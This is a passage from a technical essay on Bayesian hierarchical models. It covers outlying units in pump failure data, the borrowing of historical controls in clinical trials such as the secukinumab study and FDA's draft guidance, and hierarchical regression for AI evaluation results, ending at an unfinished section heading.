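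These figures assume that the true rates are known. Short records add uncertainty about which plant is worst and how bad it is. Record lengths can also distort the tail. López Droguett and colleagues simulated 200 groups of components in which those with low failure rates had the longest records. The fitted population was biased towards low rates until all the records were longer. Real records could show the same pattern if operators shut down equipment that fails often.

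With a dozen plants, any 99.9th percentile therefore depends on the assumed shape of the population. Engineering knowledge can make that assumption reasonable. Engineers may know that operators would notice and replace a pump that failed every few hundred hours, which limits the tail, or that one common manufacturing defect would raise the failure rate a hundredfold, which lengthens it. An analyst can put such knowledge into the model as an upper limit on the rate or as a separate group of defective units, and then state how much of the tail comes from it.

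## Units that do not fit the population

Some sets of records include a unit that differs from the others by more than the assumed population allows, such as a pump with a manufacturing defect. If the population has thin tails, like a gamma or a lognormal, the model may pull the unit's estimate towards the others and hide how bad the unit is. Or it may widen the population to fit the unit, so that the estimates for all the other units draw less on the pooled data.

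### Ten pump systems at Farley 1

Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh (1986), in *Robust empirical Bayes analyses of event rates*, proposed a population that lets an outlying unit resist pooling, and tried it on the Farley 1 pump failures. Their log-Student-t population replaces the lognormal's bell curve with a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails. With θ = ln λ, its density is proportional to

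[1 + (θ − μ)² / (nτ²)]^(−(n+1)/2)

The degrees of freedom n control the tails. As n grows, the density approaches the lognormal, and τ becomes the between-unit standard deviation. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh choose n by hand, mostly n = 5, because they doubt that data from a few units could determine n accurately.

The gamma population that makes the pump counts most probable has a shape of 0.82 and a rate of 1,260 hours. The best-fitting log-Student-t with n = 5 has a centre of 30 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and a scale τ of 1.19. The table gives the posterior means under these two fits, with all rates in units of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

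| System | Failures | Hours | Raw rate | Gamma | Log-Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 94,320 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 15,720 | 6.4 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 5 | 62,880 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 14 | 125,760 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 5,240 | 57 | 59 | 52 |
| 6 | 19 | 31,440 | 60 | 61 | 59 |
| 7 | 1 | 1,048 | 95 | 79 | 68 |
| 8 | 1 | 1,048 | 95 | 79 | 68 |
| 9 | 4 | 2,096 | 191 | 144 | 149 |
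| 10 | 22 | 10,480 | 210 | 194 | 200 |

The two populations give similar answers, even for system 10. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh also found little sign that the gamma shrinks the largest rates too much, and suggest that using it may be relatively harmless. But the fitted population is so wide that none of the ten systems is an outlier. System 10 is only 1.6 scale units from the centre.

Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh suspected that the width came from mixing different kinds of pump. The four systems with the most operating time (1, 3, 4 and 6) run continuously, and the other six run intermittently or on standby. The continuous systems together had 43 failures in 314,400 hours, or 14 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, compared with 90 × 10⁻⁵ for the other six.

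This grouping explains much of the spread, but it also creates outliers. System 6's failure rate is seven times the combined rate of the other three continuous systems. System 2 failed once, but the combined rate of the other standby systems predicts about 24 failures. Whether a pump is an outlier depends on which pumps the analyst compares it with.

### What system 6 does to the other continuous pumps

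The log of a raw rate based on x failures has a sampling variance of about 1/x. In a lognormal population, the weight on the population centre is therefore roughly

(1/τ²) / (x + 1/τ²)

so the population counts for as much as 1/τ² failures of the unit's own.

Systems 1, 3 and 4 differ by no more than chance would produce. If engineers still expect some real variation and set τ to 0.3, 90% of pumps fall within a factor of 1.6 of the median. The population then carries as much weight as 11 failures, so the estimate for system 1, which has five failures of its own, puts 69% of its weight on the population centre. Adding system 6 to the group raises τ to about 1.0 in a moment fit to the log rates. The population then carries as much weight as one failure, and system 1's weight on the centre falls to 17%.

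With the wider population (τ = 1.0), system 6's estimate is 56 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, close to its raw rate of 60 × 10⁻⁵. If τ is held at 0.3 and the centre at the other three systems' combined rate of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, the estimate falls to 24 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the raw rate. A single outlier has little effect on the spread of a large group. Among a hundred similar pumps, system 6 would raise τ only from 0.3 to about 0.36, and its estimate would be 30 × 10⁻⁵. An outlier therefore tends to remove the benefit of pooling in a small group and to be hidden by pooling in a large one.

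### The size of the pull

We can measure the pull of the population in failures. If the estimate λ̂ is the rate at the peak of the posterior for log λ, then

λ̂T = x − pull

so the population in effect removes some failures from the record of a bad unit. (For a gamma population, λ̂ is also the posterior mean.) Let d be the distance between ln λ̂ and the centre of the population. The centre is μ for the lognormal and the log-Student-t, and ln(a/b) for the gamma. The pull is then

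lognormal: d/τ²

gamma: a(e^d − 1)

log-Student-t: (n + 1)d / (nτ² + d²)

The table shows the pull, in failures, when τ = 0.3 and n = 5. It also includes a gamma with shape 10.6, which has the same relative spread as the lognormal.

| Estimated rate relative to centre | Gamma | Lognormal | Log-Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 11 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| 5 times | 42 | 18 | 3.2 |
| 20 times | 201 | 33 | 1.9 |
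| 100 times | 1,050 | 51 | 1.3 |

The pull towards the central rate grows with distance under the gamma and the lognormal. Under the log-Student-t, it peaks at d = τ√n, which is about twice the central rate here, and then falls towards zero. For System 6, the log-Student-t pull is equivalent to removing about three of its 19 failures, which gives an estimate of 51 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The estimate is 24 × 10⁻⁵ under the lognormal and 19 × 10⁻⁵ under the gamma.

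The t population prevents strong shrinkage toward the centre only for units with enough failures. Suppose system 7, with one failure in 1,048 hours, belonged to the same population. Its raw rate is 11 times the central rate. At that distance, the population's pull toward the centre is equivalent to removing 2.3 failures, more than the one observed, so the estimate drops to 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, almost the centre. With slightly more failures, the posterior can have two peaks, one near the centre and one near the raw rate. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh point out this possibility but did not find it in their data.

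They also simulated 15 units with long-tailed log rates 200 times. In one setting, the mean squared error for the unit with the largest rate was 0.33 using a t population with n = 4, 0.35 with n = 50 (almost a lognormal) and 0.32 without pooling. For the middle unit, it was 0.019, 0.020 and 0.030. Pooling with n = 4 therefore helped the middle unit about as much as pooling with n = 50, and harmed the extreme unit only slightly less.

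In these calculations τ was fixed at 0.3. When the analyst estimates τ from the data, an outlier can still inflate the spread of the t population. Far from the centre, the t density is proportional to τ^n, so a distant outlier multiplies the likelihood for τ by τ^n. An ordinary unit with a long record multiplies it by about 1/τ, as long as τ is not too small. With n = 5, one outlier cancels the effect of about five ordinary units, which is more than the continuous group has. A smaller n reduces this effect, but in a group of four pumps the prior on τ has to keep the population narrow.

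### Mixtures with a probability of belonging

A contaminated population makes the outliers a separate component:

p(θ) = (1 − ε) N(θ | μ, τ²) + ε N(θ | μ, k²τ²)

Here N is the normal density, ε is the share of outlying units and k is how many times wider their distribution is. Analysts usually choose k by hand. They can estimate ε from a large data set, but not well from a dozen units with one or two outliers.

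Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) fit such a model to individual observations by alternating two steps. The first assumes that the outliers are known, corrects for them and draws the parameters. The second assumes that the parameters are known and calculates the probability that each observation is an outlier. For failure data, this probability is

P(unit i is an outlier) = ε mᵢ₁ / [ε mᵢ₁ + (1 − ε) mᵢ₀]

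where mᵢ₀ and mᵢ₁ are the probabilities of the unit's count, averaged over the main and the wide component.

The exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, gives every unit its own probability of belonging to the main group. It comes from Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*. One use is the basket trial, which tests one drug in several groups of patients, for example with different cancers. Whiley (2017), in *An adaptive phase II basket trial design*, writes out the model for the log-odds θᵢ of a response in patient group i:

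with probability pᵢ: θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

with probability 1 − pᵢ: θᵢ ~ N(mᵢ, sᵢ²)

The analyst chooses pᵢ, mᵢ and sᵢ, together with a normal prior for μ and a half-normal prior for τ. The data update the estimates of μ and τ and the probability that each group belongs to the population. Groups may prove more or less similar than they looked beforehand. The trial's designers can also specify several exchangeable groups. If a unit falls outside the main group, its record does not affect τ, because sᵢ does not depend on τ. This avoids the inflation of τ that remains with a t population.

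The same structure works for log failure rates. If the main group of continuous pumps stays centred at 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour with τ = 0.3, and the separate distribution has the same centre but a standard deviation of 1.5, System 6's 19 failures are about 16,000 times as probable under the separate distribution as under the main group's. Even a 99% prior probability that System 6 belongs to the main group would fall below 1%, and the system's estimated failure rate would be close to its raw rate.

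System 7's single failure is only 1.4 times as probable under the separate distribution as under the population distribution, so the probability that the system belongs to the population falls from 50% to 41%. Its expected rate would be 10 × 10⁻⁵ if it belonged and 46 × 10⁻⁵ if it did not. The model's estimate of 31 × 10⁻⁵ is a weighted average of these two quite different possibilities.

Making the separate distribution very wide, as an analyst might do to stay neutral, favors the main group. With a standard deviation of 10, the probability that system 7 belongs to the main group rises to 68%. This happens because a very wide distribution spreads its probability over rates that no pump could have, so it assigns little probability to any particular count. Trial statisticians face the same choice of width when they use a mixture to guard against misleading historical controls.

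### Letting the data form groups

EXNEX needs a main group specified in advance. A Dirichlet process lets the number of groups vary. Its simplest form assigns units one at a time. After n units have joined groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the next unit has these prior probabilities:

joins existing group k: nₖ / (α + n)

starts a new group: α / (α + n)

All members of a group share one rate, drawn from a base distribution. Unlike the histogram with Dirichlet weights, this model has no fixed cells. The analyst chooses the base distribution and either sets the concentration α or gives it a prior. Before any data, the expected number of groups among ten units is 2.9 when α = 1, and it rises with α. The data inform the number of groups, which units belong together and each group's rate.

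The Farley counts fit three groups well. The combined failure rates are 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for systems 1 to 4, 62 × 10⁻⁵ for systems 5 to 8, and 207 × 10⁻⁵ for systems 9 and 10. To reassign system 7, which had one failure in 1,048 hours, a sampler multiplies the number of other systems in each group by the probability of that record at the group's rate. If we ignore the chance of a new group, system 7 joins the three groups with probabilities of 18%, 55% and 27%, respectively. The sampler repeats this thousands of times for every unit, so a unit with little data moves between groups and its estimate reflects the uncertainty about which group it belongs to.

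These groups do not match how the pumps operate. The first contains three continuous systems and one standby system, and the second contains continuous system 6 and three standby systems. Clustering finds pumps with similar failure rates but does not explain the similarity. A new pump has no failure record to show which group it belongs to, but its operating mode is known in advance. A regression on operating mode may therefore predict its rate better, even if it fits the existing ten less closely.

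Clustering is also used in clinical trial design. *Precision Generalized Phase I-II Designs* clusters patient subgroups with similar dose and outcome patterns and borrows strength only within a cluster. In the paper's simulations, this did better than similar designs that treated all patients alike or ran a separate trial for each subgroup. Those results are evidence only for the conditions simulated, and a dozen pumps with few failures each would give a clustering model much less information.

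### Detecting an outlier

Handbook priors also need checking. O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data* repeats a caution from Idaho National Laboratory's 2020 data update that analysts who use the update's industry distributions as priors for a plant should check that they are consistent with the plant's own data.

In a posterior predictive check, the analyst simulates new data sets from the fitted model and counts how often they are as extreme as the real one. For the twelve German plants, the natural quantity to compare is the largest failure count, which was seven. Under the best-fitting gamma population, a plant has a 3% chance of seven or more failures, and 30% of simulated sets of twelve plants contain at least one such plant. The check does not flag the plant with seven failures, because that plant's data helped to widen the population it is compared with.

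Leave-one-unit-out prediction avoids this problem. The analyst fits the population without one unit, predicts that unit's count and repeats this for every unit. Fitting the other eleven German plants by moments gives a narrow population, under which the twelfth plant has a 0.06% chance of seven or more failures. The analyst checks all twelve plants, so this chance is multiplied by twelve, but it is still less than 1%. The seven failures would be less surprising under a hierarchical model, which keeps some weight on wider populations.

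Both checks have little power when failures are rare. Suppose an ordinary unit expects one failure over its record and all ordinary units have the same rate. A rule that flags fewer than 1% of ordinary units needs at least five failures to flag a unit. It would flag a unit with three times the ordinary failure rate 18% of the time, and one with five times the rate 56% of the time. If an ordinary unit expects only 0.1 failures, two failures are enough, but a unit with five times the ordinary rate would be flagged only 9% of the time. Real variation between ordinary units lowers these detection rates further. The checks are similarly weak for an AI model with a few dozen test runs and a low failure rate.

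### Setting inconvenient units aside

An analyst who wants a low failure rate for a new pump could abuse a robust model by calling system 6 an outlier and basing the forecast on the other three systems. Deleting system 6 has the same effect, but a mixture model gives a probability that system 6 belongs with the others, which a reviewer can dispute. With a t population, a reviewer can also see how strongly each unit is pulled toward the centre. At system 6's estimated rate, the pull per unit of distance is about 12% of what it is near the centre.

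This openness helps only if the forecast includes the outliers, because reporting only the main group in effect deletes system 6. The 99th percentile for a new pump is 17 × 10⁻⁵ per hour if it certainly belongs to the main group, but 58 × 10⁻⁵ if the analyst believes it has a 10% chance of falling outside.

The data leave that chance uncertain. With a uniform prior on the share of pumps that belong, three members and one outlier give an expected share of 67% and a 90% range from 34% to 92%. An analyst could also change the result by adjusting the starting probabilities and the separate distribution after seeing the counts, as the change from 41% to 68% for system 7 shows. As with the prior on τ, the analyst should fix these choices before looking at the data and test them on simulated records. Trial designers already have software for such tests. Boehringer Ingelheim's *Bayesian Hierarchical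 Models for Basket Trials* (2026) simulates trials under chosen scenarios and reports how often EXNEX and an earlier hierarchical model would lead to each decision.

Units that look unusually good should get the same scrutiny. A robust model fitted to system 2 and the other standby pumps would leave system 2's estimate near its low raw rate. The pump may be more reliable, or its operators may not have recorded every failure, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

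## What clinical trials learned about borrowing from historical controls

A randomised trial assigns some patients to a new drug and the others to a control treatment, such as a placebo. Earlier trials in the same disease have often given that placebo to hundreds of people. If their results can replace part of the new control group, the trial needs fewer patients and gives fewer of them a placebo, which helps most when the disease is rare. Here the units are the trials' control groups, the exposure is the number of patients in each group, and the rate is the share of those patients who respond.

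Most such trials still randomise some patients to the control treatment, and the results of these concurrent controls give some indication of whether the older control groups were a fair guide. A nuclear plant's own record serves the same purpose in Kaplan's second stage, but trial statisticians have studied much more closely what happens when the old and new data disagree.

### Pocock's conditions

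In 1976 Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions for combining historical controls with randomised ones:

1. The historical patients received a precisely defined standard treatment, identical to that of the new controls.
2. They took part in a recent study with the same eligibility rules.
3. The study evaluated the treatment by the same methods.
4. Important patient characteristics, such as age and severity of disease, were distributed similarly.
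5. The same organisation ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators.
6. There is no other reason to expect different results.

*Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) finds that historical data only occasionally meet these conditions exactly. Supportive care improves, definitions of outcomes change, and bacteria become resistant to drugs. A subtler problem is stage migration, which *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* (Ghadessi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) also discusses. More sensitive diagnosis places milder cases in a given stage of disease, so outcomes at that stage improve even if treatment has not changed. Ghadessi and colleagues report that untreated historical controls have had worse outcomes than the controls in randomised trials, so a useless drug can look effective when it is tested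 against historical controls.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used Pocock's conditions as a checklist. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* describes a trial of the epilepsy drug Lamictal XR in which all 223 patients received one of two doses. The sponsor considered a placebo unethical and used the control arms of eight earlier epilepsy studies instead. FDA staff compared the studies' timing, baseline medication and regions, and an advisory committee voted 14 to 0 to accept the approach. But the trial had no concurrent controls, so its data could not show whether the control rate had changed.

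### Four ways to discount old controls

The power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

p(θ | old data) ∝ L(θ | old data)^a₀ × p₀(θ)

Here θ is the control response rate and p₀ is its prior before any data. If p₀ is a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and r of n old patients responded, the result is a beta distribution with parameters α + a₀r and β + a₀(n − r). Each old patient counts as a₀ of a new one. If the statistician fixes a₀ in advance, the discount is the same whatever the new trial finds.

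The commensurate prior lets the new data affect the discount. With θ now on the log-odds scale, it assumes

θ_new ~ N(θ_old, 1/κ)

where κ has its own prior. A large κ means that the old and new rates are almost equal. If the concurrent controls differ sharply from the old ones, the posterior moves towards smaller values of κ and the model borrows less. With one old trial and a flat prior on the population mean, the usual hierarchical model has this same form, with 1/κ = 2τ². As with τ when there are few units, the prior on κ matters a great deal.

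The meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior uses several old trials. The statistician fits a hierarchical model to their control groups and takes the predictive distribution for a new unit:

p_MAP(θ_new) = ∫ p(θ_new | μ, τ) p(μ, τ | old data) dμ dτ

This is the trial version of Kaplan's generic distribution.

The robust MAP prior, which Heinz Schmidli and co-authors proposed in 2014, adds a vague component with weight w:

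p_robust(θ) = (1 − w) p_MAP(θ) + w p_vague(θ)

The weight w is the prior probability that the old trials are irrelevant to the new one. Bayes' theorem updates w to w′ using the concurrent controls' results, as it does for outlying units in the EXNEX model. w′ is higher than w when those results are more probable under the vague component than under the component based on the old trials.

Statisticians measure how much a prior contributes by its effective sample size, the number of new patients who would provide as much information. For a beta prior, this is the sum of its two parameters.

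### The secukinumab trial

Novartis used a MAP prior in a phase II trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The outcome was whether a patient met a standard definition of 20% improvement at week 6. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the control results from eight earlier trials.

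| Historical trial | Patients | Responders | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 23 | 21% |
| 2 | 44 | 12 | 27% |
| 3 | 51 | 19 | 37% |
| 4 | 39 | 9 | 23% |
| 5 | 139 | 39 | 28% |
| 6 | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 7 | 78 | 9 | 12% |
| 8 | 35 | 10 | 29% |

The counts add up to 127 responders among 513 patients, although the paper's text gives 533 patients. For the new control arm, the trial used a beta prior with parameters 11 and 32, which has a mean of 26% and an effective sample size of 43. Because of this prior, the trial could assign four patients to secukinumab for every one on placebo.

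In the final comparison, 15 of 24 patients on secukinumab responded, compared with 1 of 6 on placebo. The trial would count as a success if the posterior probability that the drug had a higher response rate than placebo was above 95%. With a Jeffreys prior for the drug and the historical prior for placebo, that probability is about 99.9%. With Jeffreys priors for both and no historical data, it is still about 98%. The drug's effect was large enough for the trial to succeed without borrowing, so the result is weak evidence that borrowing works. The historical data were more valuable in planning, when nobody knew how large the effect would be.

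### Why 513 patients count for about 40

A power prior with a₀ = 0.084 would turn the data from the 513 patients into a beta distribution with parameters 10.6 and 32.4, which is close to the prior the trial used. Each historical patient therefore counted for about a twelfth as much as a new one. The discount is this heavy because of differences between trials.

On the log-odds scale, one patient contributes information of p(1 − p), where p is the response rate. If the between-unit standard deviation τ is known and V is the remaining variance of the estimated population mean, the effective sample size is approximately

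1 / [p(1 − p) × (τ² + V)]

More patients in the old trials reduce V but leave τ² unchanged. The next table applies this formula to the eight trials with p = 25%. Its last column assumes that each trial had an unlimited number of patients.

| τ | Effective sample size, actual trials | Effective sample size, unlimited patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 513 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 242 | 474 |
| 0.2 | 94 | 119 |
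| 0.355 | 35 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 19 |
| 0.87 | 6 | 6 |

Weber and colleagues estimate τ, the standard deviation between trials, with a half-normal prior of scale 1 and get a posterior median of 0.355. At that value, adding unlimited patients to the eight historical trials would make them worth only three more patients in the new trial, and an unlimited number of historical trials would be worth only 42. The 95% range for τ runs from 0.04 to 0.87. The eight trials would be worth more than 400 patients if τ were 0.04, but about six if it were 0.87.

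Relying on a homogeneity test would have hidden this uncertainty. The chi-square statistic for the eight response rates is 13.8 on 7 degrees of freedom. If the true rates were identical, a value this large or larger would occur 5.5% of the time. An analyst who pools whenever the p-value is above 0.05 would have used all 513 patients at full weight, giving a prior twelve times as strong as the one Novartis chose.

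Effective sample size also depends on how the analyst defines it. The MAP prior that Weber and colleagues fit has a mean of 26% and a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. A single beta distribution with these values is worth only 23 patients, but the MAP prior has a different shape. They approximate it with a mixture of four beta distributions, from one worth 128 patients with 47% of the weight to one worth about 7 with 14%. If the concurrent controls differ from the historical ones, weight shifts to the components worth fewer patients, so even the ordinary MAP prior offers some protection.

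### What happens when the control rate changes

The beta prior with parameters 11 and 32 offers no such protection, because with six concurrent controls it always has 43/49, or 88%, of the weight in the control estimate. The table shows the consequences for the secukinumab design, calculated with a normal approximation. The false positive rate is the chance of declaring success for a drug that does nothing, and power is the chance of declaring success for a drug that raises the response rate by 30 percentage points.

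| True control rate | Bias in the control estimate | False positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +9 points | below 0.1% | 55% |
| 25% | +0.5 points | 2% | 83% |
| 35% | −8 points | 14% | 97% |
| 45% | −17 points | 40% | above 99% |

Without borrowing, the power at a control rate of 25% would be about 43%, so the old data nearly double it when they match the current control rate. If the control rate has risen, the prior makes the placebo look too weak, and an ineffective drug often passes. The same bias causes the high power in the lower rows. If the control rate has fallen, the prior makes the placebo look too good, and the trial loses power.

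*Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* also finds a modest gain when old and new controls agree. In its simulated survival trial, using the old data at full weight raised power from 79% to 93% for a large effect, but only from 21% to 23% for a small one. Most of the gain was already present at a₀ = 0.3, so discounting the old data heavily may sacrifice little power.

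Adding a vague component to the MAP prior limits the harm from borrowing. Weber and colleagues calculate the false positive rate with the full MAP prior and with a robust version in which w is 0.2.

| True response rate in both arms | MAP prior | Robust MAP prior |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 32% | 19% |
| 75% | 60% | 17% |

The robust prior still allows a false positive rate of 19% at a response rate of 50%, because a handful of controls is too few to detect a conflict reliably. Suppose the vague component is uniform, w is 0.2 and the informative component is the beta prior from the trial. After the actual result of one responder in six, w′ falls to 10%. After four responders in six, w′ would be only 45%, and the control estimate would also be 45%, well below the observed 67%. With 16 responders among 24 controls, the same observed rate, w′ would be 95%. Trials that borrow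 cut the control arm on the assumption that current controls resemble historical ones, and the cut makes that assumption harder to check.

An adaptive method can also discard historical data that seem consistent with the new data. *Nonparametric Bayesian approach for dynamic borrowing of historical control data* (2024) reanalyses the secukinumab data with several methods, including SAM-MAP, which uses the new data to set the mixture weight. SAM-MAP borrows almost nothing, although the new result of one responder in six patients is consistent with the historical rate.

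### Is the false positive rate the right standard?

Regulators usually require a false positive rate of at most 2.5% in a one-sided test. Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth argue in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (2019) that borrowing typically cannot increase a trial's power if the trial must keep strictly to such a limit. In the secukinumab design, for example, the statistician would have to raise the threshold for success to keep the false positive rate at 5% even when the control rate is 45%. Power at a control rate of 25% would then drop to about 33%, compared with 43% without borrowing.

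The limit is strict because it must hold at every control rate, including improbable ones. A Bayesian can instead average the false positive rate over the control rates that the old trials make plausible. For the secukinumab design, the false positive rate averaged over the beta prior is about 5%, which matches the success threshold. If the new trial is another draw from the same population, the more frequent low false positive rates offset the occasional high ones.

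This defence fails if the control rate has a trend. When supportive care improves every year, the next trial will probably have a higher control rate than the old ones, and averaging over their population understates the risk. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether the old and new trials are exchangeable. A sponsor who can defend that assumption has a good case for using the average, but one who expects a trend should model it or borrow less. Hatswell and colleagues note that none of the usual borrowing methods guarantees the nominal false positive rate.

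### Choosing which old trials to use

The choice of trials can matter more than the choice of method. Removing trial 7 from the secukinumab data would raise the pooled response rate only from 25% to 27%, but with a moment fit it would make the prior about ten times as strong as the one Novartis used. The remaining seven trials differ by less than chance would produce on average, so the fit would set τ to zero and count all 435 patients at full weight.

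Selection of controls has also complicated real approvals. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* describes how the sponsor of Defitelio, a drug for a dangerous liver complication of stem-cell transplants, searched 6,867 patient records for historical controls. An independent committee, unaware of the patients' outcomes, reduced these to 123 and later to 32. The second reduction came after an interim analysis found that survival among the controls was well above the rate in the literature. There may have been good medical reasons for the later exclusions, but because they followed that finding, it is hard to judge them apart from their effect on the result. FDA approved the drug on the totality of the evidence, including consistent survival results in other studies.

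### The regulatory position

In January 2026 FDA published a draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. It concerns trials whose main conclusion rests on a Bayesian analysis. FDA issued the draft for comment and marked it "Not for implementation", and even a final version would be non-binding.

The draft says sponsors should set the rules for selecting sources before they search, and explain every source they exclude. They should consider evidence both for and against the drug, and fix the prior in the trial protocol. The draft suggests that sponsors may benefit from choosing the borrowing method before they know the results of the trials they will borrow from. For each source, they should examine differences in patients, outcomes and standard of care, and how recent the data are. The draft says patient-level data are preferable because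 sponsors can use them to adjust for known differences.

Sponsors should then report the effective sample size across the plausible range of outcomes and simulate conflicts between the prior and the new data. FDA advises against using the false positive rate to measure how much a trial borrows, because borrowing already assumes that the old data are relevant and because adaptive methods borrow less when the data conflict. When a trial borrows, the usual 2.5% limit on that rate may not apply, and the sponsor can propose a success criterion based on the posterior probability. Ji (2026) stresses in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that permission to use Bayesian methods comes with these demands for justification.

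According to the draft, sponsors have most often proposed informative priors for paediatric trials and rare diseases. One precedent is Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infection. FDA approved it in 2022 after a phase 3 analysis that borrowed from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product. Borrowing a randomised comparison in this way requires fewer assumptions than borrowing control groups alone. If outcomes improve for all patients over time, a historical control rate will be out of date, but the difference between two randomised arms may change little.

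### Borrowing for AI tests

Evaluators of AI models could adopt several of these practices without changing their tests. They could decide which older models to include before looking at the failure counts, and list those they left out. They could also report the prior's effective sample size next to the number of new runs, to show readers how much a low estimated failure rate depends on data from other models. A robust prior would reduce the borrowing if a new model behaved very differently from the older ones.

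Trials in ankylosing spondylitis share a definition of response and a time at which to measure it, but AI tests have no comparable standard protocol. Two evaluators may give the same model different prompts, numbers of attempts or scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and turns its outputs into actions). The resulting failure rates may differ for reasons unrelated to the models, and a hierarchical model that omits these choices will include those differences in τ.

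AI tests also lack a concurrent randomised control arm. An evaluator can rerun an older model, if it is still available, on the new test to learn whether the test has become harder. But only the new model's own runs can provide evidence about whether it belongs to the same population as the older models, and they provide little when failures are rare.

Suppose older models suggest a failure rate of 1%, with a beta prior worth 100 runs, and the evaluator makes the prior robust by adding a uniform component with a weight of 20%. A new model with a true failure rate of 5% has a 21% chance of no failures in 30 independent runs. After such a result, the weight of the uniform component would fall to about 1%, and the estimated failure rate would be about 0.8%. The estimate would then rely more on the older models, even though their failure rate is much lower than the new model's.

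## Hierarchical regression models of AI evaluation results

A hierarchical regression can separate differences between AI models from the effects of prompts, tasks and scaffolds by giving each source of variation its own standard deviation. This works only if the tests vary enough for the analyst to tell the sources apart.

### Runs, tasks, benchmarks and models

Evaluators often run a model several times on each task and draw tasks from several benchmarks. Each run belongs to one task and each task to one benchmark, so the data are nested. They are also crossed, because several models attempt the same tasks, sometimes through several scaffolds.

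Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate execution noise, which makes runs of the same task come out differently, from differences between tasks. With I tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is

V_task / I + V_run / (I × R)

Extra runs of the same tasks reduce only the second term. New tasks reduce both.

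A basic regression for the number of successes x in n runs of one model on one task is

x ~ Binomial(n, p)

logit(p) = β + task + benchmark + model + scaffold

Using the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the logit raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, and a rate of 2% to 5%. The last four terms are random effects. For example, the effects of the individual models come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ_model, and the analyst estimates τ_model from the data. Tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds each have their own standard deviation. The regression partially pools the effects within each of these four families, so an effect with little data shrinks towards zero. The intercept β is a single number rather than a draw from a population.

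Pooling across tasks makes the estimate for a task with few runs more stable, and it needs data from only one model. Pooling across models uses other models' results to help estimate the performance of the model of interest, as Kaplan's procedure uses data from other plants. If the analyst gives each model a separate intercept with a fixed prior, the regression pools across tasks but not across models.

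Pooling across tasks is much more common. For example, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues estimate the chance that a model solves a coding task at least once in k attempts. They fit an empirical Bayes prior to the tasks' success rates, so they need fewer attempts per task.

### HiBayES and its prior on the spread

The UK AI Security Institute has published a framework and software for such regressions. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the framework with three examples and recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, since a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

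Their first example has one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The units are the two domains:

logit(p_j) = domain_j,  domain_j ~ N(m, σ²),  σ ~ HalfNormal(0.1)

m = μ + s × z,  μ ~ N(0, 1),  s ~ HalfNormal(0.5),  z ~ N(0, 1)

The estimated success rate is 0.47 for coding, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.49, and 0.84 for reasoning, with an interval from 0.83 to 0.85. Averaging all the answers would give an overall score of 0.78, because 84% of the items test reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the two domains' success rates.

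The prior on σ conflicts with these data. It puts 95% of its probability below 0.2, but the two domains are 1.78 apart on the log-odds scale, which gives a sample standard deviation of 1.26. If we treat the two rates as known, the posterior for σ peaks at about 0.35. The domain scores hardly change, because the data from thousands of items outweigh the population distribution. The coding score moves by about half a percentage point.

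The prior has much more influence on predictions for a third domain. With σ near 0.35, the regression gives a more than 90% chance that the third domain's score will fall between the first two. Exchangeability alone, before anyone has seen a score, gives a one in three chance. The interval for the overall score also depends heavily on the priors, because the regression has only one z and the data cannot separate μ from s × z.

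With few items, the same prior would change the domain scores themselves. Suppose the model answered 9 of 20 coding items (45%) and 17 of 20 reasoning items (85%) correctly. The regression would estimate about 63% for coding and 65% for reasoning, whereas a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 would give roughly 50% and 75%. An evaluator who used the published prior on a small test could therefore miss a large weakness in one domain. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting, which would show that the published prior hardly allows domains to differ.

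They also check the sampler. They run four Markov chains and use the non-centred form to help them converge. They look for divergences, which are numerical failures of the sampler, and compare the variation between chains with the variation within them. They also ask for an effective sample size at least as large as the number of draws in one chain. These checks can show that the software calculated the posterior correctly, but not that the prior was reasonable.

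### Two models on four benchmarks

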